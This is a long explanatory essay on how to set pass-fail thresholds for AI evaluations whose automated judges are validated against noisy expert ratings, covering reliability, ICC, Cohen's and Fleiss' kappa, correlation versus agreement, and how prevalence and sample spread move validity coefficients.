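# Setting pass-fail thresholds for AI evaluations scored against noisy human ratings

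## What is being measured, and which two thresholds are at stake?

An AI evaluation gives an AI system a fixed set of tasks and scores its outputs. When every task has one right answer, a program can check the outputs against an answer key. But much of what developers, buyers and regulators want to know requires judgement, such as whether a chatbot's medical advice is safe or whether a bank could use a spreadsheet that an AI agent built. People competent to make these judgements are scarce and expensive, so evaluators have turned to automated scorers, which are programs that mark outputs in place of a person. An automated scorer that is itself a language model is usually called a language-model judge.

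Automated grading is attractive largely because it costs less. RAND, the American research organisation, compared several automated methods and found that a fairly simple one, built on a single rubric, matched or exceeded the accuracy of human graders in several cases, while taking less than a thousandth of the time and money. Those human graders were not experts, so where a test depends on expert judgement, somebody still has to show that automated grades can replace expert ones.

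### One evaluation from start to finish

A hypothetical developer will release a health-advice chatbot only if fewer than 5% of its answers are unsafe. The developer gives the chatbot 4,000 prompts, and a language-model judge marks each answer as acceptable or unsafe. It marks 180 answers, or 4.5%, as unsafe. Doctors also mark a random 400 of the answers without seeing the judge's marks. These 400 answers, with both sets of marks, form the calibration set. The correlation between the two sets of marks is 0.74, which the developer considers respectable. The developer then passes the chatbot because the judge's 4.5% is below the 5% limit.

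The judge flagged 18 of the 400 answers. The doctors flagged the same 18 and 14 more, for a total of 32, or 8%. By the doctors' ratings, the chatbot misses the target by a wide margin. The figure of 0.74 doesn't show this because it reduces the 400 pairs of marks to one number, which leaves out whether the judge or the doctors flagged more answers.

The numbers are invented, but the procedure is common. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that follows much the same steps. MLCommons (2025) bases its grades on responses to 24,000 test prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. A group of specialised language models labels each response as violating the benchmark's standard or not, and people rate a small percentage of the responses to verify those labels. The share of violating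 responses determines a grade on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. Excellent requires a share of no more than 0.1%. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the benchmark gives one overall grade because non-technical users face yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release or buy a system.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the procedure a general form. An evaluator has a small set of outputs with human labels, a much larger set labeled only by a judge, and a tolerance that the system's true failure rate must stay below. One illustration uses 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a tolerance of 25%.

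### The acceptance minimum and the pass mark

The developer in the example relied on two thresholds but stated only one. The stated threshold, 5%, is the pass mark, the value that the AI system's result must reach or, as here, stay below. It applies to the AI system and is expressed in whatever unit the test counts. The unstated threshold is the acceptance minimum, the lowest correlation (or similar statistic) at which the developer would have accepted the judge. It applies to the scorer (here, the judge) and is expressed as a coefficient, usually with a maximum of 1.

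Some practical guidance clearly separates the two thresholds. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises developers to set an acceptable level of agreement or correlation in advance, for example a correlation above 0.7 for continuous scores. It also advises them to use judges mainly for screening and regression testing (checking that a new version has not become worse), and not as the final certifier in high-stakes decisions, so a judge may meet the minimum and still be unfit to decide the verdict. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a procedure for deciding whether to release chatbots that answer from retrieved documents, requires a fresh comparison with human labels for every new domain before a judge's scores may influence the decision. It sets an absolute minimum of 30 labelled cases for a rough check and asks for 100 or more for a validation that can support decisions; until that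 validation is done, the judge's scores are for review only.

More often, though, evaluators see a good coefficient and then trust everything the scorer produces. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, reviewed how researchers use language-model judges and found that they typically choose a judge, tune it, let it score all the cases, and report its correlation with some reference as the overall evidence of validity. Many users skip even the correlation and assume that earlier studies have validated judges for their own task too. Feng and colleagues call treating a judge's output as ground truth "blind trust".

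The argument for the licence is that if the scorer's marks follow the experts' marks, they can replace them, so the failure rate computed from the scorer's marks is the one the experts would have reported and can be compared directly with the pass mark. *GENIUS* (2026), a benchmark for image generation, reports correlations of about 0.96 between its judge and five human experts and concludes that the judge is a "reliable and effective alternative to human evaluation". *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) validates a judge on 100 responses that one expert had scored, then uses it to set a human baseline, improve the prompt and compare models from several providers.

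A more careful version of the argument compares the scorer's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tests AI agents on investment-banking work. Two experienced bankers independently labelled every criterion, and a third settled their disagreements. The automated verifier matched the settled label 88.2% of the time, while the two bankers matched each other 84.6% of the time. The verifier's Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, was 0.756, within the human range of 0.692 to 0.815. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, likewise compares a kappa of 0.746 with the agreement among human raters and calls it strong validity evidence.

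This is decent evidence that replacing one human grader with the program would do little harm to the marking of a single output. The same may not hold for a failure rate, which adds up thousands of marks. When many graders share the work, one grader's severity partly offsets another's leniency. When a single program does all the marking, any bias toward severity or leniency affects all 4,000 marks. The verifier and the bankers differed on 11.8% of labels. If the verifier was harsher about as often as it was more lenient, the total would be almost unchanged, but if the differences went mostly one way, the total would shift. We can't tell which happened from the kappa alone.

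High overall accuracy can be misleading when most responses are safe. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) reports that the automated scorer was right on 70.4% of 1,320 responses that people had labelled. The paper judges this sufficient for the benchmark and adds that accuracy on the full set of 560,170 responses must be higher, since 95.2% of those are labelled "not unsafe" and the scorer does better on such responses. Accuracy on the full set probably is higher, but that is little reassurance, because if 95% of a set is safe, a program that approved every response would be 95% accurate and would report a failure rate of zero.

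### What an expert's rating contains

So far the doctors have served as the yardstick. Yet two doctors who read the same answer will sometimes mark it differently, and any comparison with the scorer inherits that noise. Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, writes each rating as a sum:

X = T + E

Here X is the observed rating, T the true score and E the error. The true score of an output is the average it would get from an unlimited number of comparable raters, so nobody can observe it directly. The error is whatever pushed this particular rating away from that average: tiredness, a misread sentence, a rater who is strict by temperament. The model assumes that errors average out to zero, and that they are unrelated both to the true scores and to one another. It follows that the variances add up:

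Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Reliability is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = 1 − Var(E) / Var(X)

If ratings have a variance of 4, of which 3 comes from real differences between the outputs and 1 from error, their reliability is 0.75. If the same raters score a more uniform batch, where real differences contribute a variance of only 1, reliability falls to 0.5 even though the error variance is still 1. Reliability is therefore a property of ratings on a particular set of outputs, and evaluators have to estimate it, usually by having several people rate the same items.

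The "true" score T can still be wrong. If all comparable doctors learned the same outdated guideline, their shared mistake is part of T, not E, so adding more raters will not expose it.

Evaluators compare the scorer with the reference score, which may be one expert's rating or a combination of several. The programming-course study used a single expert. AILuminate took the majority vote of three raters for the data that trained its scorers. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), which tests language models as business advisers, averaged the ratings of 16 experts. Under the classical model, independent errors partly cancel in an average, so a mean of 16 ratings is much less noisy than a single rating.

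Such a comparison provides evidence of what psychologists call criterion validity, the extent to which a measure relates to an outcome that people accept as the standard (the criterion). The textbook example compares entrance examination scores with the grades that students later earn. In an AI evaluation, the automated scorer is the measure and the reference score is the criterion. The validity coefficient is the correlation, or a related agreement statistic, between the two. Because the criterion contains error, even a perfect scorer would have a coefficient below 1. Agreement with one chosen reference is also only one aspect of validity, as Chehbouni and colleagues point out.

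### Same order or same values

A scorer can match the experts in two senses. Association means that it puts the outputs in the same order as they do, and agreement means that it gives the same values. Here are five outputs on a ten-point scale, with a scorer that is always one point too high:

| Output | Expert rating | Automated score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
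| E | 5 | 6 |

The correlation is exactly 1, because adding a constant to every score does not change it, yet none of the scorer's ratings match the experts'. If the system needs an average of 3.5 to pass, it fails on the experts' average of 3 and passes on the scorer's average of 4. If the test instead counts every output below 4 as a failure, the experts find three failures in five and the scorer finds two.

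The extra point doesn't affect rankings if it is the same for every system. *GENIUS* reports that its model rankings stayed identical when a second judge replaced the first, which is good support for the ranking but doesn't show whether either judge puts a given system on the right side of a pass mark. Because a pass mark is fixed, it requires agreement, at least on average.

Real scorers do show such offsets. In the study of business advice, the judge's scores and the experts' averages on one dimension had a rank correlation of 0.70, which many evaluators would accept, but the judge's mean was 3.50 on a five-point scale and the experts' was 4.59. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found offsets in the opposite direction: two small open models scored on average 23.0 and 9.5 points higher than the human reference. Their correlations with it were also poor, at 0.28 and 0.34,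 so an acceptance minimum of 0.7 would have rejected both models but not the judge of business advice.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) draws the same distinction in its review of medical applications and recommends interpreting the two kinds of statistic separately. Across the 13 studies for which it compares correlations between judges and experts, the correlations range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. They describe how well the judges order outputs, so a hospital could not use them to determine whether a system's error rate is below some limit.

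### Which way the errors run

A false pass occurs when an evaluation passes a system that truly misses the pass mark, and a false fail occurs when it rejects a system that truly meets it. In Feng and colleagues' statistical test, a false pass is the Type I error, certifying an unreliable model, and their procedure caps its probability at a level the evaluator chooses. A false fail is the Type II error, which needlessly withholds a useful system.

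These terms refer to the verdict on the whole system and not to the mark on a single output. That matters because the same bias in a scorer can cause a false pass in one test and a false fail in another:

| Kind of test | What the result measures | The system passes if the result is | Scorer bias that leads to a false pass | What a false pass does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Share of harmful outputs | Low | Overlooks harmful outputs | Clears a system that should have been stopped |
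| Dangerous capability | Success at hazardous tasks | Low | Gives too little credit for success | Clears a system that should have been stopped |
| Usefulness | Quality of ordinary work | High | Gives too much credit | Accepts poor work |

A familiar worry is that AI judges are more lenient than people. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) had both assess explanations of software failures. The judges passed about 90% of the explanations on brevity, and the people passed 58%. If a usefulness test required, say, 75% of explanations to pass on brevity, the system would pass with the judges' ratings and fail with the people's.

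In a dangerous-capability test, the concern is that a scorer will be too strict, which can make the model look safer than it is. In the system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic stated in advance which results it would regard as notable on its automated biology evaluations. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, the threshold was a score above 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Scoring the first task 0.02 lower would have put its result below the threshold. For another of these tests, on evading the screening of DNA orders, Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic scoring may exclude some valid approaches and may pass some designs that would not yield a working virus. Anthropic does not rely on any of these thresholds alone, and combines the results with reports from experts and non-experts who probed the model by hand.

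Evaluators can also choose which error they would rather make. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the AILuminate scorer so that it would seldom label a violating response as safe. As a result, it has a high rate of false alarms. Scorer error is the largest source of error they have observed in the benchmark. Most grades compare a system with reference systems that went through the same scorer, which offsets much of the bias. The Excellent grade instead compares the measured share of violating responses directly with 0.1%, so the bias is not offset. A scorer that wrongly flagged two harmless answers in every thousand would deny that grade to a system that had produced no violating responses.

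## How noisy are expert ratings, and how is the noise measured?

An evaluator measures the noise in expert ratings by having several experts rate the same outputs independently and checking how closely they agree. The right statistic for measuring agreement depends on whether the experts give scores or labels, how many of them rate each output, and whether every expert rates every output.

### Scores on a scale

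For scores, most studies report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is an estimate of reliability. Suppose that every expert on a panel scores every output. The scores then vary because the outputs differ, because some experts are stricter than others, and for all sorts of other reasons, which go together into a residual:

Var(X) = Var(outputs) + Var(raters) + Var(residual)

The ICC for a single rater is the share of this total that comes from the outputs. If the three variances are 2, 1 and 1, it is 2/4 = 0.5. When the reference score is the mean of k experts, averaging divides the rater and residual variances by k:

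ICC for a mean of k raters = Var(outputs) / [Var(outputs) + (Var(raters) + Var(residual))/k]

Averaging four experts' ratings gives a reliability of 2/(2 + 2/4) = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a single expert. Papers usually write the single-expert figure as ICC(2,1) and the averaged figure as ICC(2,k). A study can truthfully report either for the same ratings, but the relevant figure depends on how many experts contribute to each reference score. If one doctor marks each answer in the calibration set, the reliability is 0.5.

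Another version, the consistency ICC, leaves the rater variance out of the denominator. Here it would give 2/3, or 0.67, for a single rater. It suits a test that only ranks systems. The absolute-agreement version above is the right one for a pass mark, because a rater's strictness then counts as error.

### What more raters buy

If an evaluator knows only the single-rater reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the mean of k raters:

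reliability of the mean = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67 for the average of two raters and 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.8 for four. Further gains in reliability require many more raters, with nine needed to reach 0.9 and nineteen to reach 0.95. The formula assumes that the extra raters are comparable to the first and that their errors are independent.

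Single-rater reliability can be far below 0.5. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had 15 counselling experts rate 18 simulated Japanese-language sessions in which one language model played the counsellor and another the client. The experts scored five outcomes, including empathy, partnership and overall quality. On four of the five, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26, so roughly 75–80% of the variance in one expert's scores came from something other than differences between the sessions.

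Reliability was 0.03 on the fifth outcome, "softening sustain talk", which is how well the counsellor handles a client's arguments against changing. The experts described the simulated clients as compliant, so they had few chances to see this skill. When outputs are similar, reliability can be low even if the raters are careful.

For averages over experts, the study reports ICCs of 0.79 to 0.84 on the first four outcomes and 0.30 on the fifth. Each session had only 8 to 10 ratings, from varying subsets of the panel, and Kiuchi and colleagues warn that these values are not direct estimates of the reliability of the session averages. The Spearman–Brown formula supports this warning. It raises single-rater ICCs of 0.20 and 0.26 to 0.79 and 0.84 with 15 raters, the size of the whole panel, but only to 0.69 and 0.76 with nine, the median number per session. Averaging nine ratings is still much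 more reliable than using one expert, but the improvement is smaller than the published range implies.

Training the experts might have helped, but probably not enough for one expert to suffice. The researchers chose not to train the panel to a common standard, partly because few evaluators would have the resources to do so each time. In earlier studies of the manual behind four of the scales, coders agreed only moderately on some dimensions even after about 40 hours of instruction and practice.

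### Labels, and the trouble with rare failures

Many safety evaluations ask for a label instead of a score. Suppose two doctors each label the same 100 chatbot answers:

| | Doctor B: unsafe | Doctor B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: unsafe | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Doctor A: acceptable | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers, but two people who labelled at random would also agree on some. Each doctor calls half the answers unsafe. If their labels were unrelated, both would say "unsafe" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of answers and both would say "acceptable" on another 25%, so chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

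kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Now suppose that unsafe answers are rare, as developers hope:

| | Doctor B: unsafe | Doctor B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: unsafe | 2 | 5 | 7 |
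| Doctor A: acceptable | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The doctors still agree on 90 answers. But because each doctor says "acceptable" 93% of the time, chance agreement is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.87, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23.

The same two doctors could have produced both tables. Suppose each doctor independently mislabels 5% of the unsafe answers and 5% of the acceptable ones. The expected counts round to those in the first table if half the answers are truly unsafe, and to those in the second if 2% are. Kappa is more than half a point lower in the second table because a smaller share of the answers is unsafe, even though the doctors' error rates are the same.

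Chance-corrected statistics can come out low on skewed labels even when the judges mostly match. For this reason *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of agreement among language-model judges, sensibly reports raw agreement as well. But the low kappa in the second table is not just an artefact. The two doctors flagged 12 answers between them and agreed on only 2. Most of each doctor's flags are false alarms, and each doctor would report a failure rate of 7% when the true rate is 2%. Kappa is a poor measure of the raters' skill here, but it reflects the quality of their "unsafe" labels fairly well, and a safety test depends on those labels.

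Real evaluations also show much higher raw agreement than chance-corrected agreement. Language teachers and other practitioners applying the pass-fail criteria of *L2-Bench* had 89.8% raw agreement but a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.362. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests the safety of AI counsellors, compared its language-model scorer with two experts on 100 dialogues and found raw agreement of 77.9% to 86.8% with kappas of 0.327 to 0.387. Those dialogues came from categories of harmful behaviour, so the rare label was probably "not harmful", but kappa falls whichever label is rare.

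### More than two raters, and gaps in the data

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends this to larger panels by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If two of three raters label an output "unsafe" and the third labels it "acceptable", one of the three possible pairs agrees. The evaluator averages this share over all outputs, then corrects for the agreement expected by chance, calculated from how often the whole panel used each label. Different raters may score different outputs, but every output needs the same number of raters.

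Large studies often can't meet that condition. *L2-Bench* aimed for three ratings per item and reached that number on only 60% of items, so it used Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for gaps. Alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

With two raters and two labels, it gives nearly the same value as kappa, 0.24 for the second table above. It also works for scores, because the evaluator can weight disagreements by size, so that a 4 against a 5 counts less than a 1 against a 5.

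| Kind of rating | Who rated what | Usual statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, with one expert as the reference | Each expert rates every output | ICC(2,1) |
| Scores, with the mean of k experts as the reference | Each expert rates every output | ICC(2,k) |
| Labels | Two raters | Cohen's kappa |
| Labels | Three or more raters, the same number for each output | Fleiss' kappa |
| Labels or scores | Any number of raters, with gaps | Krippendorff's alpha |

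These statistics can give different values for the same ratings, so an alpha of 0.6 in one study and an ICC of 0.7 in another don't show which panel agreed more. The names researchers give to ranges of values, such as "substantial" agreement, are conventions.

### Slips, severity and disagreement

An evaluator can't tell from these figures why the experts differ. A tired doctor who overlooks a dangerous sentence might label the same answer correctly tomorrow. A doctor who scores everything half a point lower than her colleagues differs in severity. Two doctors may also disagree about what counts as harmful, in which case the gap between their ratings varies from answer to answer and recurs when they rate the same answer again.

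Expert ratings differ because experts make slips, vary in severity, and disagree about particular outputs. To separate these sources, an evaluator needs each expert to rate some outputs twice, far enough apart to have forgotten the first rating. Slips are differences between an expert's own two ratings, and severity is the difference between experts' averages over the same outputs. Any remaining differences that recur in the second ratings are disagreement about particular outputs. Few studies collect second ratings, and without them the residual combines slips and disagreement.

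Severity is the easiest to measure, and it can be large. In *L2-Bench*, 221 practitioners rated how authentic the benchmark's tasks were and how adequate its marking criteria were. Stable differences between raters accounted for 27% of the variance in the first set of ratings and 33% in the second. The paper also calls this share an ICC, but it is the raters' share of the variance, so a high value means that raters differ more in severity. In the paper's model, the remaining 67% to 73% combines real differences between items with plain error, so it doesn't support the paper's interpretation that practitioners track a shared sense of quality.

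A couple of unusual raters can cause much of the disagreement in a panel. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) asked six people with legal training to judge, on a five-point scale, whether 120 excerpts of technical documentation complied with the European Union's AI Act. Three of them rated each excerpt. Alpha was 0.651, but it rose to 0.786 without two raters whose biases were −0.917 and +0.600 points. Marino and colleagues kept all the ratings to avoid picking raters after seeing the results. That was the right decision, because agreement among the raters who remain after dissenters are removed isn't evidence about experts in general.

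A rater's strictness affects a pass mark more than its share of the variance suggests, because slips largely cancel in an average over thousands of outputs, while strictness doesn't. If an automated scorer does all the marking, its strictness or leniency also stays in the average, and repeating its runs doesn't remove it. Kiuchi and colleagues ran four language-model judges three times each on the counselling sessions. The ICC between runs was as high as 0.96 for some judges and outcomes, yet all four judges scored overall quality more than a point above the expert panel on a five-point scale.

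### Disagreement about what counts as harmful

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages on eight factors. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising on examples and discussing their differences. Single-rater intraclass correlations (ICCs) still ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range only to 0.223–0.556. Disagreement was among the widest on responses about suicide and self-harm, and narrowest on those about attention-deficit disorder.

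The lowest value was for the factor on whether the AI made its own limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5. Another spread scores across 3, 4 and 5, and the first gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the second scored 4. The interviews suggest that the two psychiatrists applied different criteria, rather than one simply being more severe. The stricter psychiatrist gave high scores only when the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Adding a constant to the stricter psychiatrist's scores could make the two averages match, but the two sets of scores still wouldn't rise and fall together, because the stricter psychiatrist's scores barely vary.

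The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States. Each rated each response once, so nobody can tell how much of the residual came from slips. The explanations also came after the ratings, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, as Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They instead use each annotator's labels to fit a simple model that predicts "safe" or "unsafe" from which of 483 safety-related concepts appear in the text. They then compare the models to see which concepts influence each annotator. When the annotators were language models, the fitted models predicted more than 80% of the labels correctly.

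Oesterling and colleagues also show that repeated disagreement isn't always about values. Some annotators misunderstand the task, for instance by labelling the user's request instead of the AI's reply, and better training fixes that. Sometimes the policy is vague and needs rewriting, as when a ban on "offensive language" doesn't make clear whether a lesson may quote it. Where people hold different views of harm, the remedy is to deliberate about whose view to use. The last two causes are hard to separate, because clarifying a vague rule usually means taking a side.

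It is uncertain how much of the disagreement over harm reflects who the raters are. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 members of the public rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Raters disagreed most about prompts of middling to high harm, such as an academic-sounding question about the objects people use to injure themselves. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, and 6.9% once the model allowed traits to act in combination. Li and colleagues interpret this as a small but systematic signal, which is fair, but personal views unrelated to any measured trait and rating mistakes could also account for much of the disagreement. They also chose the prompts to include many borderline cases, so the spread of ratings is a poor guide to the spread on ordinary test sets.

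Safety ratings are not always this noisy. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 transcripts for defence and 50 responses for harm. Their single-rater ICCs were 0.912 and 0.853, respectively. They agreed less on verdicts, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.68. One plausible reason for the contrast with psychiatry is that whether a text would help someone make a weapon is a more technical question, with more facts that specialists share, than what tone a chatbot should take with a suicidal stranger.

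When experts hold different standards, an output has no single true score. If raters differ only by slips, their long-run average is the score each would give without slips. If they differ in severity, the average reflects a middling standard, and they still rank the outputs in the same order. But suppose doctors fall into two camps, and one camp considers any answer about drug doses unsafe unless it tells the user to consult a doctor. Out of 100 of a chatbot's answers, both camps fail 4, and the stricter camp fails another 6, so the failure rate is 4% for one camp and 10% for the other. If passing requires a failure rate under 5%, the chatbot passes by one standard and fails by the other. If the camps are equal in size, the average failure rate is 7%, which matches neither camp's rate.

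Recruiting more doctors doesn't solve this problem. If the evaluator takes the majority label from a very large panel, the failure rate is 10% when 51% of the doctors belong to the stricter camp and 4% when 49% do. The result would be highly repeatable, but it would depend on which doctors were recruited. Many safety datasets use three-person panels. If these are drawn from an evenly divided profession, the majority label on each contested answer is equally likely to follow either camp.

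An evaluator can restore a single true score by writing down the standard and asking every doctor to apply it, even if they disagree with it. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help, because experts who talk until they agree may just be conforming, and adjudication would make some of them abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. Their objection is strong if the aim is to learn what psychiatrists think, but weaker for a pass-fail test, because someone has to choose a standard anyway and doctors can apply it without endorsing it. If no one is willing to choose, the evaluator can report both failure rates, 4% and 10%, and pass the chatbot only if both are below the threshold.

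## How is a validity coefficient computed, and what changes its value?

Once the experts and the scorer have marked the same outputs, the evaluator has to reduce the pairs of marks to a coefficient. Several formulas are in common use, and they can give quite different values for the same marks. Here are eight outputs on a ten-point scale:

| Output | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
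| Expert rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Automated score | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

The scorer puts the outputs in nearly the right order, swapping only C with D and G with H. But its scores are two points too high on average, at 6.5 compared with the expert's 4.5.

### Coefficients for scores

Pearson's correlation, usually written r, measures how closely the pairs of marks follow a straight line:

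r = Cov(X, Y) / [SD(X) × SD(Y)]

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average product of the two marks' distances from their raters' means. In the example it is 5.0, and each standard deviation is √5.25, so r = 5.0/5.25 = 0.95. Because each distance is measured from the rater's own mean, adding a constant to all of one rater's marks doesn't change r.

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's formula applied to ranks instead of marks. It therefore does not depend on the size of the gaps between marks, and a single extreme mark distorts it less. It is also 0.95 here, because both sets of marks are runs of consecutive whole numbers.

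Kendall's tau compares the outputs two at a time. A pair is concordant if the expert and the scorer put the two outputs in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders:

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Eight outputs make 28 pairs, of which 2 are discordant, so Kendall's tau is (26 − 2)/28 = 0.86. With an acceptance minimum of 0.9, this scorer would pass on Pearson's or Spearman's correlation but fail on Kendall's.

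Quadratic weighted kappa extends Cohen's kappa to ordered grades by weighting each disagreement by the square of its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed mean squared difference / mean squared difference expected by chance)

The evaluator computes the chance figure by pairing every expert rating with every automated score. The observed figure is 4.5 and the chance figure is 14.5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 4.5/14.5, or 0.69.

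Lin's concordance coefficient serves the same purpose for continuous scores:

concordance = 2 × Cov(X, Y) / [Var(X) + Var(Y) + (mean of X − mean of Y)²]

This is 10/14.5, or 0.69 again. The results match because the two formulas are algebraically the same if the evaluator divides by n rather than n − 1 when computing the variances. The last term in the denominator is the squared difference between the means, which lowers the coefficient whenever the scorer is too generous or too strict.

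| Coefficient | Scores as given | After subtracting 2 from every automated score |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Spearman | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Kendall | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Lin's concordance | 0.69 | 0.95 |

The shift changes only the last two coefficients. For this reason, Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, argue that developers should judge essay-marking programs by agreement and use rank correlation only as a supplement. The same argument applies to a test with a fixed pass mark.

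Still, a reader can't tell the cause from a value of 0.69 alone. A scorer that was two points too strict would get the same value, and an unbiased scorer that ordered the outputs less well could too. Reporting the difference between the two means distinguishes these cases and takes one line.

### Coefficients for pass-fail labels

For labels, the evaluator counts four kinds of output: those that both the experts and the scorer call failures (a), those that only the experts call failures (b), those that only the scorer does (c), and those that neither does (d). The phi coefficient is:

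phi = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

If scores below a cut of 5 count as failures, the eight outputs give a = 2, b = 2, c = 0 and d = 4. Phi is then 8/√192 = 0.58, and Cohen's kappa is 0.50. Subtracting two points from the automated scores before applying the cut would raise both coefficients to 1, because the remaining swaps don't move any output across the cut.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, reviewed how 24 papers report the agreement between language-model judges and people. They note that on binary labels, Pearson's, Spearman's and the tie-corrected Kendall correlation all equal phi, which is often called the Matthews correlation coefficient in machine learning. Converting marks to ranks only relabels them when there are just two values. Reporting all three correlations for pass-fail labels therefore gives no more information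 than reporting one.

Kappa equals phi when the scorer and the experts flag the same number of outputs, and otherwise it is closer to zero. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore treat the gap between the two as a measure of how far the scorer's flagging rate is from the experts'. But the gap can be small even when the rates differ a lot. For the health chatbot described at the start, the judge flagged little more than half as many answers as the doctors, yet phi is 0.74 and kappa is 0.70.

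### How the sample of outputs moves the coefficient

Like reliability, a correlation rises when the outputs differ more in quality. If an evaluator keeps only the four middle outputs in the example, C to F, Pearson's r falls from 0.95 to 0.80, even though the scorer's marks for those outputs haven't changed.

The general pattern is easy to calculate. Suppose that a scorer reproduces the expert's rating plus a random error with a variance of 1, unrelated to the rating. Then:

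r = √[Var(expert ratings) / (Var(expert ratings) + 1)]

The coefficient r is 0.89 if the expert ratings have a variance of 4, 0.71 if the variance is 1, and 0.45 if it is 0.25. An evaluator can thus raise the coefficient by adding a few excellent outputs and some gibberish to the calibration set. This can also happen unintentionally, because a set that mixes answers from weak and strong chatbots will have a wide spread of ratings, while the answers of the one chatbot under test may all be of similar quality.

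With labels, a low share of failures lowers the coefficient, as it lowered the two doctors' kappa. The table below follows one scorer that catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs, assuming that the expert labels are correct:

| Real failures | Raw agreement | Phi | Kappa | Failure rate by the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 47.5% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 13.5% |
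| 2% | 94.9% | 0.48 | 0.40 | 6.7% |

If the minimum acceptable coefficient were 0.7, this scorer would pass on the first two sets and fail on the third. Evaluators often add known failures to a calibration set, because 400 outputs with a 2% failure rate contain only eight. This is a sensible way to learn how many failures the scorer catches, but the coefficient then describes the enriched set rather than the outputs the scorer will mark.

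Yannakoudakis and Cummins object to kappa because it varies with the share of essays that deserve to pass. In one of their examples, kappa is 0.60 when half the essays deserve to pass but 0.49 when 80% do. They argue that kappa overstates chance agreement, since trained examiners don't guess at random. They recommend Gwet's AC coefficient, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.60 and 0.67 in the same two cases.

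That proposal is reasonable for essay grades but would be a poor one for safety tests. If 5% of outputs are failures and a scorer never flags anything, Gwet's coefficient is 0.95. Kappa is 0, which is appropriate for a scorer that can't tell failures from acceptable outputs.

The same caution applies to another of Yannakoudakis and Cummins's examples, which they regard as a paradox. One program agrees with the examiners on 40% of essays and has a kappa of 0.12, while another agrees on 65% and has a kappa of 0. But the second program passes 75% of the good essays and 75% of the bad ones, so its verdicts contain no information about quality. It would pass 75% of a class even if nobody deserved to pass, and its pass rate is close to the true 80% only by coincidence.

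The number of grades also affects a validity coefficient. Yannakoudakis and Cummins gradually merged the grades of English exam scripts from a 40-point scale down to three. All the coefficients changed, and quadratic weighted kappa fell the most. A coefficient computed on a 40-point scale therefore doesn't show what value the same scorer would get with three grades.

### Ties and abstentions

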